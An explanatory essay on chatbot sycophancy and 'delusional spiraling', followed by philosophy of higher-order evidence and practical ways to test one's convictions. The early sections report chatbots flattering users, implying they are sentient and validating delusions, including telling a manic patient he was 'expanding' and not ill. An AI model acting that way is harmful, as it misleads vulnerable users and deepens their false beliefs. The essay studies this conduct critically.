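Since 2025, journalists and doctors have reported cases of people who became convinced of extraordinary claims during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the accountant Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness and began by using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Following its replies, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

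Researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, trace it partly to training. Developers adjust a model to produce more of the kinds of replies that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. A chatbot's agreement may therefore partly repeat the user's own opinion instead of independently confirming it.

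### Can a perfect reasoner be misled?

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who always revises her beliefs correctly by Bayes's rule. She starts out 50% sure of a claim, for example that vaccines are safe, which in the model is true. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, with her confidence setting the odds. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says the opposite.
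2. The chatbot draws two facts at random. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot presents one fact. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one chooses whatever best supports what she has just said. In one version it can also make facts up.
4. The user revises her confidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60 divided by 40). If she sees 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, her odds reach about 130 to 1 in favour of the false view, which makes her more than 99% sure of it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations.

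Even a chatbot that states only truths can mislead her if it is always sycophantic. When she voices the false view, it can cite a true fact for that view unless both facts support the truth, so 64% of its replies support her mistake. Once her confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, she voices the false view so often that most replies support it. If such conversations went on long enough, about 15% would end with her 99% sure of the false view.

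Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more simulated users became falsely certain than with an impartial chatbot, whether or not the sycophantic chatbot could make things up. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could make things up, half of the simulated users became falsely certain.

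So far, the user reasons perfectly but does not suspect that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows this is possible and estimates from the chatbot's replies how often it happens. She became falsely certain much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot at some levels of sycophancy. If the chatbot could invent facts, the risk was greatest at moderate levels, because constant flattery was easier to detect. If it stated only truths, the risk remained even at high levels, probably because its selection of truths was harder to detect.

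Her remaining risk is small. Her assumptions are now correct, so when she is 99% sure, she should be right about 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can therefore become 99% sure of the false view in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

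The model also leaves out friends, books and other sources that might correct her. More importantly, it starts with a claim she thinks is as likely to be true as false. Someone who thought there was a one in a million chance that her neighbour was sending her coded signals would voice it about once in a million messages. The rest of the time, a sycophantic chatbot would support her belief that he was not. The model explains how a chatbot could turn a possibility someone already takes seriously into a certainty, but not why anyone takes an outlandish possibility seriously.

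### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, most chats were with GPT-4o, an older version of ChatGPT. Another language model labelled each message, and in a sample of 560, its labels matched those of a majority of human raters 78% of the time.

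The users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its replies and attributed great significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. More than 70% of its replies showed some form of sycophancy, but that figure includes replies that merely summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show that chatbots flattered these users more than they flattered other users.

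People may come to take an outlandish idea seriously after first treating it as fiction. In the logs, one participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 19 users to study how users and chatbots influence each other. A user's delusional messages were easier to predict from the chatbot's earlier replies and the user's own messages together than from the user's messages alone. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. Added up over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. A user who has read the same endorsement 20 times may feel well supported, but the later replies mostly follow from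 the earlier ones and from what she wrote herself.

Better prediction doesn't prove that such replies caused more delusional messages, because a user whose illness was getting worse might have written more of them even if the replies had been different.

### A man who asked ChatGPT about mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. Shah and Morrin had the full transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o. About a week before he came to hospital, he took a large dose of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it.

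The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, one reply began "You're not broken. You're expanding". Another suggested that people who thought he was having a mental health crisis did not understand his awakening. When he asked whether its answers were correct, the chatbot said they were, which gave him no independent check on them.

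He refused an antipsychotic, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him, and under his care plan he was not allowed to use ChatGPT. He improved over the next two weeks, then had a milder relapse before recovering. Later he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. A second model could have disagreed with the first, although models trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

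Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, and they cannot tell whether the chatbot contributed. The conflict between the chatbot's replies and his treatment is easier to show.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) write in *Characterizing the spiral* that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They think the comparison with *folie à deux* is only partly useful, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on. Instead, the user and the chatbot develop the idea together.

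OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people a week. But the estimate can't show how many of them would have been ill without using ChatGPT, because people who already have psychosis use chatbots too.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at an American medical centre for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They found 28 whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. The search would have missed patients whose clinicians did not record their chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but 24 had already had outpatient treatment. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing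 symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only three.

Reports from the public suggest less prior psychiatric illness. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project. They judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Of all 185 accounts, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 6% a psychotic disorder.

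The true share with earlier diagnoses is probably higher than reported. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned one, compared with 9% of the 90 accounts by relatives, friends and others, who may not have known about a diagnosis or thought to mention it. All of these people chose to report harm, so the accounts cannot show how common such harm is among users in general.

Sleep loss and drug use also recur in the published cases. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of a 26-year-old woman who believed she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had lost 36 hours of sleep and had started taking stimulants again.

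An experiment would best show whether chatbots can make healthy people deluded, but researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions. They can test milder effects. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Rathje and colleagues that sycophantic chatbot replies make people surer of what they already believe. If that holds up, chatbots can make people more certain without giving them any evidence, whether or not they can cause delusions.

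## How far to trust your own judgement when you may be impaired

A hospital doctor diagnoses an embolism, and a nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she planned to use, and then sees that she is flying at 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs thinking and usually begins unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes both cases from the philosopher David Christensen. They involve higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. The patient's symptoms and the fuel gauge have not changed, but most people would say that the doctor and the pilot should now be less sure.

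Evidence that someone's judgement is impaired affects only the person it is about. A doctor's lack of sleep gives her reason to doubt the conclusion she drew from a set of test results, but it gives no reason for doubt to a well-rested colleague who drew the same conclusion from the same results. By contrast, a red light shining on a wall gives everyone who can see the wall less reason to think it is red.

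In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) also imagines a drug that ruins people's logical reasoning but leaves them feeling normal. A volunteer learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and confidently concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in his coffee, that it affects 80% of people, and that those affected almost always get such puzzles wrong. His conclusion is correct and follows from what he knows, but it seems reckless for him to stay as sure of it as he was.

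### The puzzle about doubting oneself

This doubt is hard to state without contradiction. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defined an anti-expert about a claim as someone who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. If the doctor knows that she believes her patient has an embolism, then to think she is an anti-expert about this claim, she would have to think that the patient does not have one, which contradicts her diagnosis. If she knows that she doesn't believe the diagnosis, she would have to think that it is true, which is also inconsistent. The nurse can say without contradiction that the doctor is wrong about this patient, but the doctor can't say it about herself.

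She can still think that some of her beliefs are false, as many of the German students did when they looked back at answers they had marked 100% certain. The contradiction arises only when she thinks this about a particular belief she still holds.

The same is true of degrees of confidence. If the doctor is 99% sure of the diagnosis and knows exactly how sure she is, the chance that she is confidently wrong is the chance that the diagnosis is false, which she puts at 1%. She can't consistently also believe that, because she is so tired, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong. To be coherent, she must either lower her confidence to 80% or deny that the chance of a mistake is so high. But if she can never accept the 20% figure while she is 99% sure, it is unclear what reason she has to lower her confidence.

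Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove limits of this kind. They think a person with evidence of her own unreliability should revise the belief, and may conclude that she was an anti-expert until now. The encyclopedia objects that a fault in her past self gives her no reason to change her present view. That objection seems hasty, because her present confidence comes from reasoning she did a few minutes ago, and if that reasoning was poor, she has a reason not to rely on the result. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further and argues that real people can sometimes become more rational by believing they are anti-experts.

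Egan and Elga still have to explain how far her confidence should fall. In their example, a teacher who has evidence that his memory is getting worse thinks a student's name is Sarah, then hears someone call her Kate. Suppose he is ten times as likely to hear this if her name is not Sarah. If he was 99% sure beforehand, he should now be about 91% sure. If he had already dropped to 90% because of his memory, he should now be about 47% sure. The encyclopedia points out that this shows what follows from starting at 90%, but not why a bad memory should have lowered his confidence from 99% to 90%.

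### Roush's re-calibration rule

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush offers a rule that gives an exact figure. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, suggests that people treat their own confidence as they would treat the reading on an instrument. Someone who knows that a thermometer reads three degrees too high does not throw it away, but subtracts three. If claims that a person holds at 90% in some field prove true 60% of the time, she should move to 60%. In symbols:

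P_new(q) = P_old(q, given that P_old(q) = x and PR(q, given that P_old(q) = x) = y) = y

Here q is the claim, P is the person's confidence in it, and PR is its objective probability, roughly how likely it is as a matter of fact. The letter x is her initial confidence, and y is how likely such a claim is to be true when she is that confident. For the doctor who is 90% sure of an embolism, x = 0.9. If diagnoses she makes with that confidence in that state are right 60% of the time, then y = 0.6.

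The rule rests on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that a person's confidence in a claim should match what she thinks its objective probability is. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident that it will land heads. The doctor knows that she is 90% sure of her diagnosis, and that when she is 90% sure, the objective probability is 60%. So she should think that the objective probability of this diagnosis is 60%, and be 60% confident in it.

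Roush avoids the anti-expertise puzzle by treating a person's confidence (P) and the objective probability (PR) as different probabilities. The doctor can coherently be 90% sure of the diagnosis while thinking that its objective probability is 60%, and she can then correct the mismatch. This works only if she is not perfectly certain how confident she is. Roush thinks nobody needs to be, because a person's confidence is an ordinary fact that she could get wrong, like the number of people who have swine flu.

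The rule can also raise a person's confidence, as when the claims she is 60% sure of turn out to be true 80% of the time. It can even reverse her opinion. Suppose Christensen's volunteer is sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. If the drug makes 80% of people answer wrongly, he should become about 80% sure that the answer is no. Egan and Elga similarly stress that a merely unreliable faculty calls for a very different response from one that tends to give wrong answers.

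The doctor does not have to keep correcting herself after she moves to 60%, because the record she used describes her first judgements, not figures she has already corrected. Even if the diagnoses she first judged 60% likely were right only half the time, that would not be a reason to lower her corrected figure to 50%.

Usually a person is also unsure how reliable she is. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, works through this for a pilot who is 99% sure that she has enough fuel and learns that half of all people at her altitude have hypoxia. If she is well, her 99% stands. If she isn't, she has no idea in which direction she has gone wrong or how far, so Roush gives the claim 50%. Her new confidence is the average:

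0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

If she thought there was a 70% chance that she was impaired, she would drop to about 65%.

### Choosing the record to use

The rule gives the right answer only if y is the right number, and the doctor's records may contain several candidates. Suppose they look like this:

| Diagnoses she was 90% sure of | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2,000 | 88% |
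| Made after more than 30 hours awake | 50 | 70% |
| Embolisms, after more than 30 hours awake | 4 | 50% |

She could justify moving to 88%, 70% or 50%, depending on which group of past diagnoses she uses. Philosophers and statisticians call this the problem of choosing a reference class. The last group is the most like her present case, but it contains only four diagnoses, two of them correct. The first group is strong evidence about her usual diagnoses but almost no evidence of how 36 hours without sleep affects her. Roush's formula does not determine which group to use, but she would probably do best to settle near 70%, or a little lower if embolisms are unusually hard to diagnose.

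Roush says that an estimate of one's own reliability should take everything relevant into account. If someone may have taken a drug, for example, this includes how likely he is to have taken it, how many people it affects, how similar he is to them, and whether it affects the kind of thinking he was doing. She also says that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain how reliable they are on one claim.

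How far to trust a conviction also depends on what it claims. Suppose the man's hunches about other people are right 60% of the time when he is 90% sure of them. He can't conclude that his neighbour is 60% likely to be sending coded signals, because most of those hunches were about common things, such as a colleague being annoyed with him. The woman has no track record for convictions like hers, and if she relies on her accuracy about everyday things she is certain of, she will end up almost as certain as she started.

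### Calibrationism

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, describes a more precise version of the pilot's case. Aisha wants to fly to Hawaii and knows that, given her instrument readings, one of two answers is 99% likely: she has enough fuel or she doesn't. After some complicated arithmetic, she correctly works out that the readings make it 99% likely that she has enough. She then learns that pilots who do such calculations at her altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time. Calibrationists hold that a person's confidence should match her expected reliability, so in their view Aisha should lower her confidence to 50%.

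In its simplest form, this view does not distinguish good reasoning from bad. Suppose Anton and Ana look at the same evidence, and Anton correctly concludes that it supports a claim while Ana concludes that it supports the opposite. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On this view, each should become 60% sure of their own conclusion, so Ana seems as rational as Anton. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz reply that both should be 60% sure of whatever the evidence actually supports. But this does not help Ana, who is mistaken about what the evidence supports.

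Christensen also says that someone who reasoned well at every step is more rational overall than someone who made a mistake and then corrected for being unreliable. Even so, Ana was sensible to drop to 60%, because she is now less wrong than she was.

Aisha's drop to 50% also assumes that the two answers were equally likely before she looked at the instruments. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) argues that a person who learns that her colour vision is no better than chance should go back to how sure she was before she looked. If she was 80% sure that the wall was red because she remembered someone painting it, she should return to 80%. Likewise, if the man accepts that his feeling is worthless as evidence, he should go back to the base rate, not to 50%.

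Treating one's reasoning as an instrument raises a problem that colour vision does not. If the instrument readings alone support the claim that there is enough fuel, Aisha should have accepted before take-off that such readings mean enough fuel, so learning about the hypoxia should not change her view. If the readings alone do not support either answer, there is nothing for her reasoning to get right. Schoenfield suggests separating the opinion a person would give at once from the one she would reach after unlimited reflection. Aisha normally bases her immediate opinion on her careful reasoning, as she would on an expert's advice, but she stops doing so when she learns that hypoxia may be impairing that reasoning.

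### Why the disputed reasoning can't vouch for itself

Aisha might try to dismiss the warning by arguing that the instruments show she has enough fuel, that she concluded she has enough fuel, and that her mind is therefore evidently working well. Calibrationists rule this out by appealing to independence, the principle that a person must judge her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question.

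Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes Alicia, who is 99% sure of a conclusion about some people's birthdays. She then learns that someone has given her a drug that makes people reach the wrong answer to such problems 30% of the time, even when they feel clear-headed. Her confidence should drop to about 70%. The facts she started from guarantee her conclusion, but if she argued from this that the drug had not affected her, she would be relying on the reasoning it might have impaired.

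Without an independent check on her answers, Aisha could also wrongly conclude that she has an excellent record. She could do the calculation on ten high-altitude flights, judge each answer correct because she felt sure of it, and count ten successes out of ten.

Alicia doesn't have to ignore everything about her reasoning. If the drug does not affect reasoning about people whose names begin with K or L, and her problem was about Karla and Layla, she may take that into account, because it is a fact about the kind of reasoning she did and doesn't assume that the reasoning was correct. Similarly, the man may doubt his belief more because he formed it at three in the morning after a week of bad sleep.

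It is harder to say how much of her own thinking a person must set aside, because if she doubts all of it, she has nothing left with which to assess the doubt. Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two versions of independence. The strict version requires her to revise any belief she has no independent reason to trust, which would leave people with very few beliefs. The milder version requires her to revise a belief only if she has an independent reason to think she is mistaken. Under the milder version, the man should revise his belief if a psychiatrist has good grounds for a diagnosis. It may not require the woman to revise hers, unless the way her certainty arose gives her such a reason, but this would not give her any evidence that her belief is true.

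### The steadfast reply

Steadfast philosophers say that Aisha should stay 99% sure, because she read the instruments correctly and her blood oxygen has nothing to do with how much fuel she has. If her evidence guarantees that she has enough fuel, it still guarantees this after she looks at the altimeter. Since people ought to believe what their evidence guarantees, she would be reasoning badly if she stopped believing it.

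Christensen accepts that Aisha would be breaking a rule. He thinks she cannot meet every demand of rationality in this situation, and that lowering her confidence is the best she can do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, other philosophers, such as Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, hold that Aisha may be confident that she has enough fuel while also thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Horowitz objects that Aisha would then have to attribute her true belief to luck. If hypoxia had kept her from giving up the belief, she would even have to be grateful for the hypoxia.

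Schoenfield explains why both sides seem to have a point. The steadfast plan would be more accurate if Aisha could follow it, but she would do better to adopt the calibrationist plan, because she may fail to follow the other one. The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows the difference:

| Aisha's plan | Average score if she reads the instruments correctly | Average score if her reading is right half the time |
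|---|---|---|
| Be 99% sure of what the instruments support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Be 70% sure of it | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Be 50% sure | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A pilot who may be impaired is choosing between the figures in the last column, so she should plan to drop to 50%. Schoenfield proves this for a wide range of ways of measuring accuracy. Horowitz objects that this approach allows plans that have little to do with evidence, such as eating a sandwich before thinking, and that different people may need different plans. These objections matter for a general theory of rationality, but much less for someone who wants to avoid a mistake, because eating first may be good advice.

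The steadfast view is least useful to the people who most need help. A pilot who has miscalculated will think that the instruments support her conclusion, and will feel as entitled as Aisha to stick to it. Defenders of the view are right that higher-order evidence can be weak. If a known practical joker says with a smirk that he has put a hallucinogen in someone's coffee, that person may reasonably carry on as before. Calibrationists can accept this, because the joke should barely change how reliable the person expects to be.

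### When an equally good judge disagrees

Disagreement is another kind of higher-order evidence. In an example of Christensen's, two friends regularly split restaurant bills and work out the shares in their heads. One evening, one gets $43 and the other $45. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often, and neither is unusually tired or drunk this time. Christensen thinks that each should become about equally confident in the two answers.

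The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each friend gets 90% of bills right, their mistakes are independent, and they never reach the same wrong answer. Out of 100 bills, both are right on 81, only the first on 9, only the second on 9, and neither on 1. They disagree on 19 bills, and the first friend is right on 9 of these, or 47%. So although each was reasonably 90% sure before they compared answers, each should be only 47% sure once they find that they disagree.

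Adam Elga's equal weight view generalises this. When a person finds that someone disagrees with her, her confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right if the two of them disagreed in circumstances like these. She can't reason that her friend must have slipped because the answer is $43, since that would break the independence requirement.

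But she can use other information. If her friend is bad at sums with sevens in them, and the bill has three sevens, her confidence should not drop as far. If her friend says that each of them owes $500 for an ordinary dinner, it should hardly drop at all. Roush explains that a $500 share is so improbable to begin with that the friend's confidence makes almost no difference. For the same reason, people need not give equal weight to the man who thinks his neighbour is signalling to him, even if he is usually as sensible as they are.

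These cases are clear because the friends have a record of settled bills, which Locke's ten sects lack. To decide whether a member of another sect is as good a judge of religion as she is, a believer would need some view about which religious beliefs are true, and she may not be able to use that view without violating independence. Elga argues that in moral disputes this protects people from wholesale doubt, because someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs has no way left to judge anyone's reliability. This limits how much disagreement can count against a sect's beliefs, but it doesn't show which sect is right.

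Able philosophers also disagree about calibrationism, so a calibrationist seems obliged to become less sure of it. Elga answers that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself, and Christensen that people should keep following calibrationism even when they have reason to doubt it. Christensen's answer is more natural, since a patient can sensibly follow medical advice that she is only 70% sure is right.

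### Confidence inside and outside an argument

An argument can also be unreliable in a way that its conclusion does not reflect. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about calculations that some disaster is extremely improbable, and the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar one the same year. If an argument makes a claim 99.9999% probable, that figure assumes that the argument is sound. To find out how confident to be, a person also has to allow for the chance that it contains a mistake:

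Confidence = (chance the argument is sound × probability of the claim if it is) + (chance it is faulty × probability of the claim if it is)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is faulty, and that the claim would then be as likely to be false as true:

0.99 × 0.999999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

The chance that the claim is false has risen from one in a million to about one in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is faulty. Even if the argument gave the claim a probability of 100%, the person could be no more than 99.5% sure. The same calculation lowered the confidence of Roush's pilot from 99% to 74.5%, but the chance of a fault was much larger in that case.

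The limit depends heavily on the assumption that the claim has a 50% chance of being true if the argument is faulty. If the claim would be 99.99% probable without the argument, a 1% chance of a fault leaves only about a two-in-a-million chance that it is false. For the man, replacing the 50% lowers the result instead. Suppose his reasoning makes coded signals 99% certain, but he allows a 40% chance that it is faulty. If it is faulty, he should fall back on the very low base rate. This gives an overall probability of about 59%, not the 79% he would get by assuming an even chance.

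A second argument helps most if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being faulty, there is a one in 10,000 chance that both are faulty. Checking the same argument twice while equally tired helps much less.

### When the estimate of reliability is impaired too

All these rules take a person's estimate of her own reliability as given. Roush says that her rule can be expected to help only if that estimate is sound, and Schoenfield sets aside impairments that also damage the ability to calibrate. Delusion may be one of those impairments.

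Suppose the man is 99% sure that his neighbour is sending signals, and agrees that if he is ill the claim is almost certainly false. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he is ill, so he multiplies 0.95 by 0.99 and gets 94%. His psychiatrist thinks there is a 90% chance that he is ill, which would make the result about 10%. The man's mistake is in his estimate of the chance that he is ill, which he made with the same judgement that led him to see the porch light as a code.

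People can also underrate their own judgement. Roush cites psychological research finding that chronic self-doubters are as intelligent as anyone else, but tend to be anxious and indecisive and to change their minds when they hear other people's opinions. Someone like this may put her reliability at 60% when it is 90%. If she follows the rule, she will abandon good judgements.

The rules can still help if an impaired person has a reliable way to learn about the impairment. The doctor does not have to notice that she is tired, because the nurse tells her how long she has been awake, and she can look up how often tired doctors make mistakes. The pilot's altimeter still works when her thinking is impaired. She can also decide before takeoff that above 10,000 feet she will not rely on her own arithmetic to extend a flight. In the air, she then only has to read the altimeter and remember that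 decision.

The man has nothing like an altimeter to show him that his judgement may be impaired. While well, he could agree to take his sister's word that he is becoming ill, but he would still have to trust her when the time came, and by then she may seem to him to be working with the neighbour. Christensen's volunteer knew about the drug, whereas Jeppsson's reasoning still felt sound to her during her psychosis. Someone who neither notices that his reasoning is impaired nor believes the people who point it out can only use these formulas with a figure that is itself a product of his illness.

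## Ways to test a conviction that cannot be checked directly

Eight tests are worth trying for someone who can't trust his own estimate of how reliable he is. They rely on written records, other people and facts such as how much he has slept. They can show that a conviction deserves less trust than it seems to, but they can't prove a claim like the unity of minds.

### Separate what happened from what you concluded

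The woman could write "I stopped noticing any boundary between myself and other people" in one column and "all minds are one" in another. The man could do the same with "the porch light flickered at ten past eleven" and "my neighbour is signalling to me". Both may be right to be sure of the first column, and separating the two helps keep them from becoming just as sure of the second.

William James used the word "overbelief" for beliefs that go beyond the experiences behind them. In *Unusual Experiences and the Problems of Overbelief and Underbelief*, the philosopher Vallicella gives two examples from his own life. Once, tormented by a quarrel, he raised his hands and said "Release me!", and peace came over him at once. Another time, while meditating, he felt that someone loved him very powerfully. He doesn't doubt that he felt this, since he described it in his journal straight afterwards.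 But it would be overbelief to call the first experience an answered prayer or the second the love of Christ. Having an experience doesn't settle whether it was of anything real or, if it was, whether the person has identified that thing correctly.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Someone who tells Vallicella that he merely experienced an electrical discharge in his brain has misdescribed what he felt. Vallicella also accuses the writer Sam Harris, a critic of religion, of overbelief for holding that meditation reveals that there is no self. A meditator may fail to find a self, but that doesn't show there isn't one. Likewise, the woman stopped noticing a boundary between minds, but she did not observe that there is none.

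The two columns are hard to keep apart when the interpretation is part of the experience. If the man has what Jaspers called a primary delusion, he might honestly write "the light signalled to me" in the first column. He can ask what a camera would have recorded, and the answer is only a flicker. The woman needs a different question, because a camera would have recorded nothing of what she felt.

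### Ask whether you would feel as sure if you were wrong

One way to test a conviction is to ask how much more likely the feeling of certainty would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The higher this ratio, the more strongly the feeling supports the belief. On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, a meditator with a doctorate in statistics tried to answer this question by comparing two theories. The mystical theory is that seekers in many traditions have independently found a truth that ordinary language can't express. The self-delusion theory is that spiritual practice deludes people so strongly that even a sceptic comes to believe the mystical theory. The meditator gave the first theory a probability of 80% and the second 15%, with a 2% chance that both were true.

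The meditator states the rival explanation more fairly than most believers do, but the figures are hard to justify. The meditator's main reason for favouring the mystical theory was that many baffling things now made sense. A deluded meditator would say the same, as people in psychosis often do. The meditator also argued that a delusion would have to be incredibly strong to survive their scientific training and attempts to diagnose themselves, but under the self-delusion theory it is that strong.

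People can take this too far, because they can invent a delusion powerful enough to explain away any belief, including the belief that they have hands. A rival explanation deserves serious weight only if its causes really occur. Drugs, seizures and psychosis do occur, and all can produce certainty like the woman's and the man's, so neither of them should treat the feeling as strong evidence.

### Make a prediction and write it down first

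A written prediction stops a person from counting whatever happens as a success. But it tests the belief only if the rival explanation doesn't predict the same thing. One meditator forecast, with 70% confidence, that a sceptical meditation teacher would turn to mysticism within ten years if he went on teaching. The meditator expected this under both explanations, so the outcome could not show which was right.

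Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbour deliberately flickers the porch light when he comes home. Predicting that the light will flicker whenever he arrives is a poor test, because a faulty motion sensor would have the same effect. He should predict instead that it will flicker for him and not for the postman. A friend could sit at the window for a few evenings and note each flicker and who was passing. If the light flickers for nearly everyone, a sensor explains it. The man might then decide that the neighbour had spotted the friend, so he should write down beforehand whether he would accept that excuse.

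The meditator found a consequence of the woman's claim, even though the claim seems to predict nothing. If everyone is really one being, people who experience this unity should be able to detect what others think and feel. The meditator mentioned a homeless man's very warm greeting as possible support, but that could easily happen if minds are separate. In a stricter test, a friend in another room would pick one of four pictures at random, 100 times, while the woman says which one she senses. She would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 40 or more right by luck in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

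If she got 25, she would probably reply that minds can be one without sharing thoughts. That may be true, but then her claim allows people to be exactly as separate as they seem, and it is hard to say what could count for or against it.

### Do good results show that an insight is true?

When an insight makes no clear prediction, people often judge it by what it does for the person who had it. LessWrong readers argued about this in 2018, after a member called Valentine published *Kenshō*, named after the Zen term for a sudden awakening short of full enlightenment. Valentine had experienced one the previous September and found what he saw so obvious that he laughed for most of two days. He insisted that it was more than a feeling of profundity, but said that words could hardly convey it to anyone who had not seen it.

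Valentine used a parable to explain why people misunderstood him. In it, people have forgotten how to look up from their phones. One of them remembers, and texts a friend, Alex, to look up. Alex sends a photo of his phone, then types that he is looking up, but everything he does is still on the screen. Valentine meant "everything is fundamentally okay" as an instruction, like "look up", but people took it as a theory that nothing matters or a promise of constant happiness.

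The parable explains why a real insight might be hard to pass on, but it assumes that the speaker has looked up. The man with the neighbour could tell the same story about people who don't see the signals. Someone in the phone world who had looked up could prove it by warning Alex about a bus before it appeared on Alex's screen, and Alex would not need to understand how he knew.

One reader asked Valentine for a series of useful insights on other subjects that he could trace to his awakening, and remarked that people sometimes can't explain a thing because they are confused. Valentine compared the request to asking the only person who understands mathematical proof to show its value to people who don't. He said they might think that person a sorcerer, but they still wouldn't understand proof. Another reader replied that beginners can see the value of proof by trying problems that proof makes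 easier.

Valentine said he could now cut through confusion more easily, work for 36 hours when he had to, and comfort people without suffering himself. He said he had noticed unconscious habits that were hurting people he cared about, and had repaired his friendship with an ex-partner. He had also changed some of the workshops he taught, and reported correctly predicting that the change would affect certain participants especially deeply. One critic complained that these benefits were vague and that nobody else had confirmed them, and compared him to a baker who announces an amazing cake but will discuss only the technique. A defender answered that people without the insight might not recognise its results, whereas everyone can recognise a cake.

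Good results support a belief only if they would be less likely if the belief were false. A map that gets a stranger to the station is probably accurate, because a wrong map would have taken her somewhere else. A coin that a nervous passenger believes is lucky may help him sleep on a plane even if it isn't lucky. Most of Valentine's benefits are like the coin's, since believing that everything is fundamentally okay could make someone calm and patient even if it isn't. The repaired friendship is better evidence, but only that he had learned something true about himself.

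The woman may become kinder after her experience, and the man may sleep better after covering his window with foil. The foil would comfort him just as much if there were no signals, so his better sleep doesn't show that it is blocking any. The meditator on LessWrong admitted having little incentive to get rid of a possible delusion because it made life so pleasant. A comforting belief therefore needs more testing, since the person who holds it is unlikely to look for mistakes.

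### Check the state you were in

A person can write down how much she slept in the week the conviction formed, what drugs or medicines she took, whether she had a fever, and whether she was unusually frightened or elated. *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* (Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which distress and agitation increased before delusions did, and others that link poor sleep to delusions in daily life.

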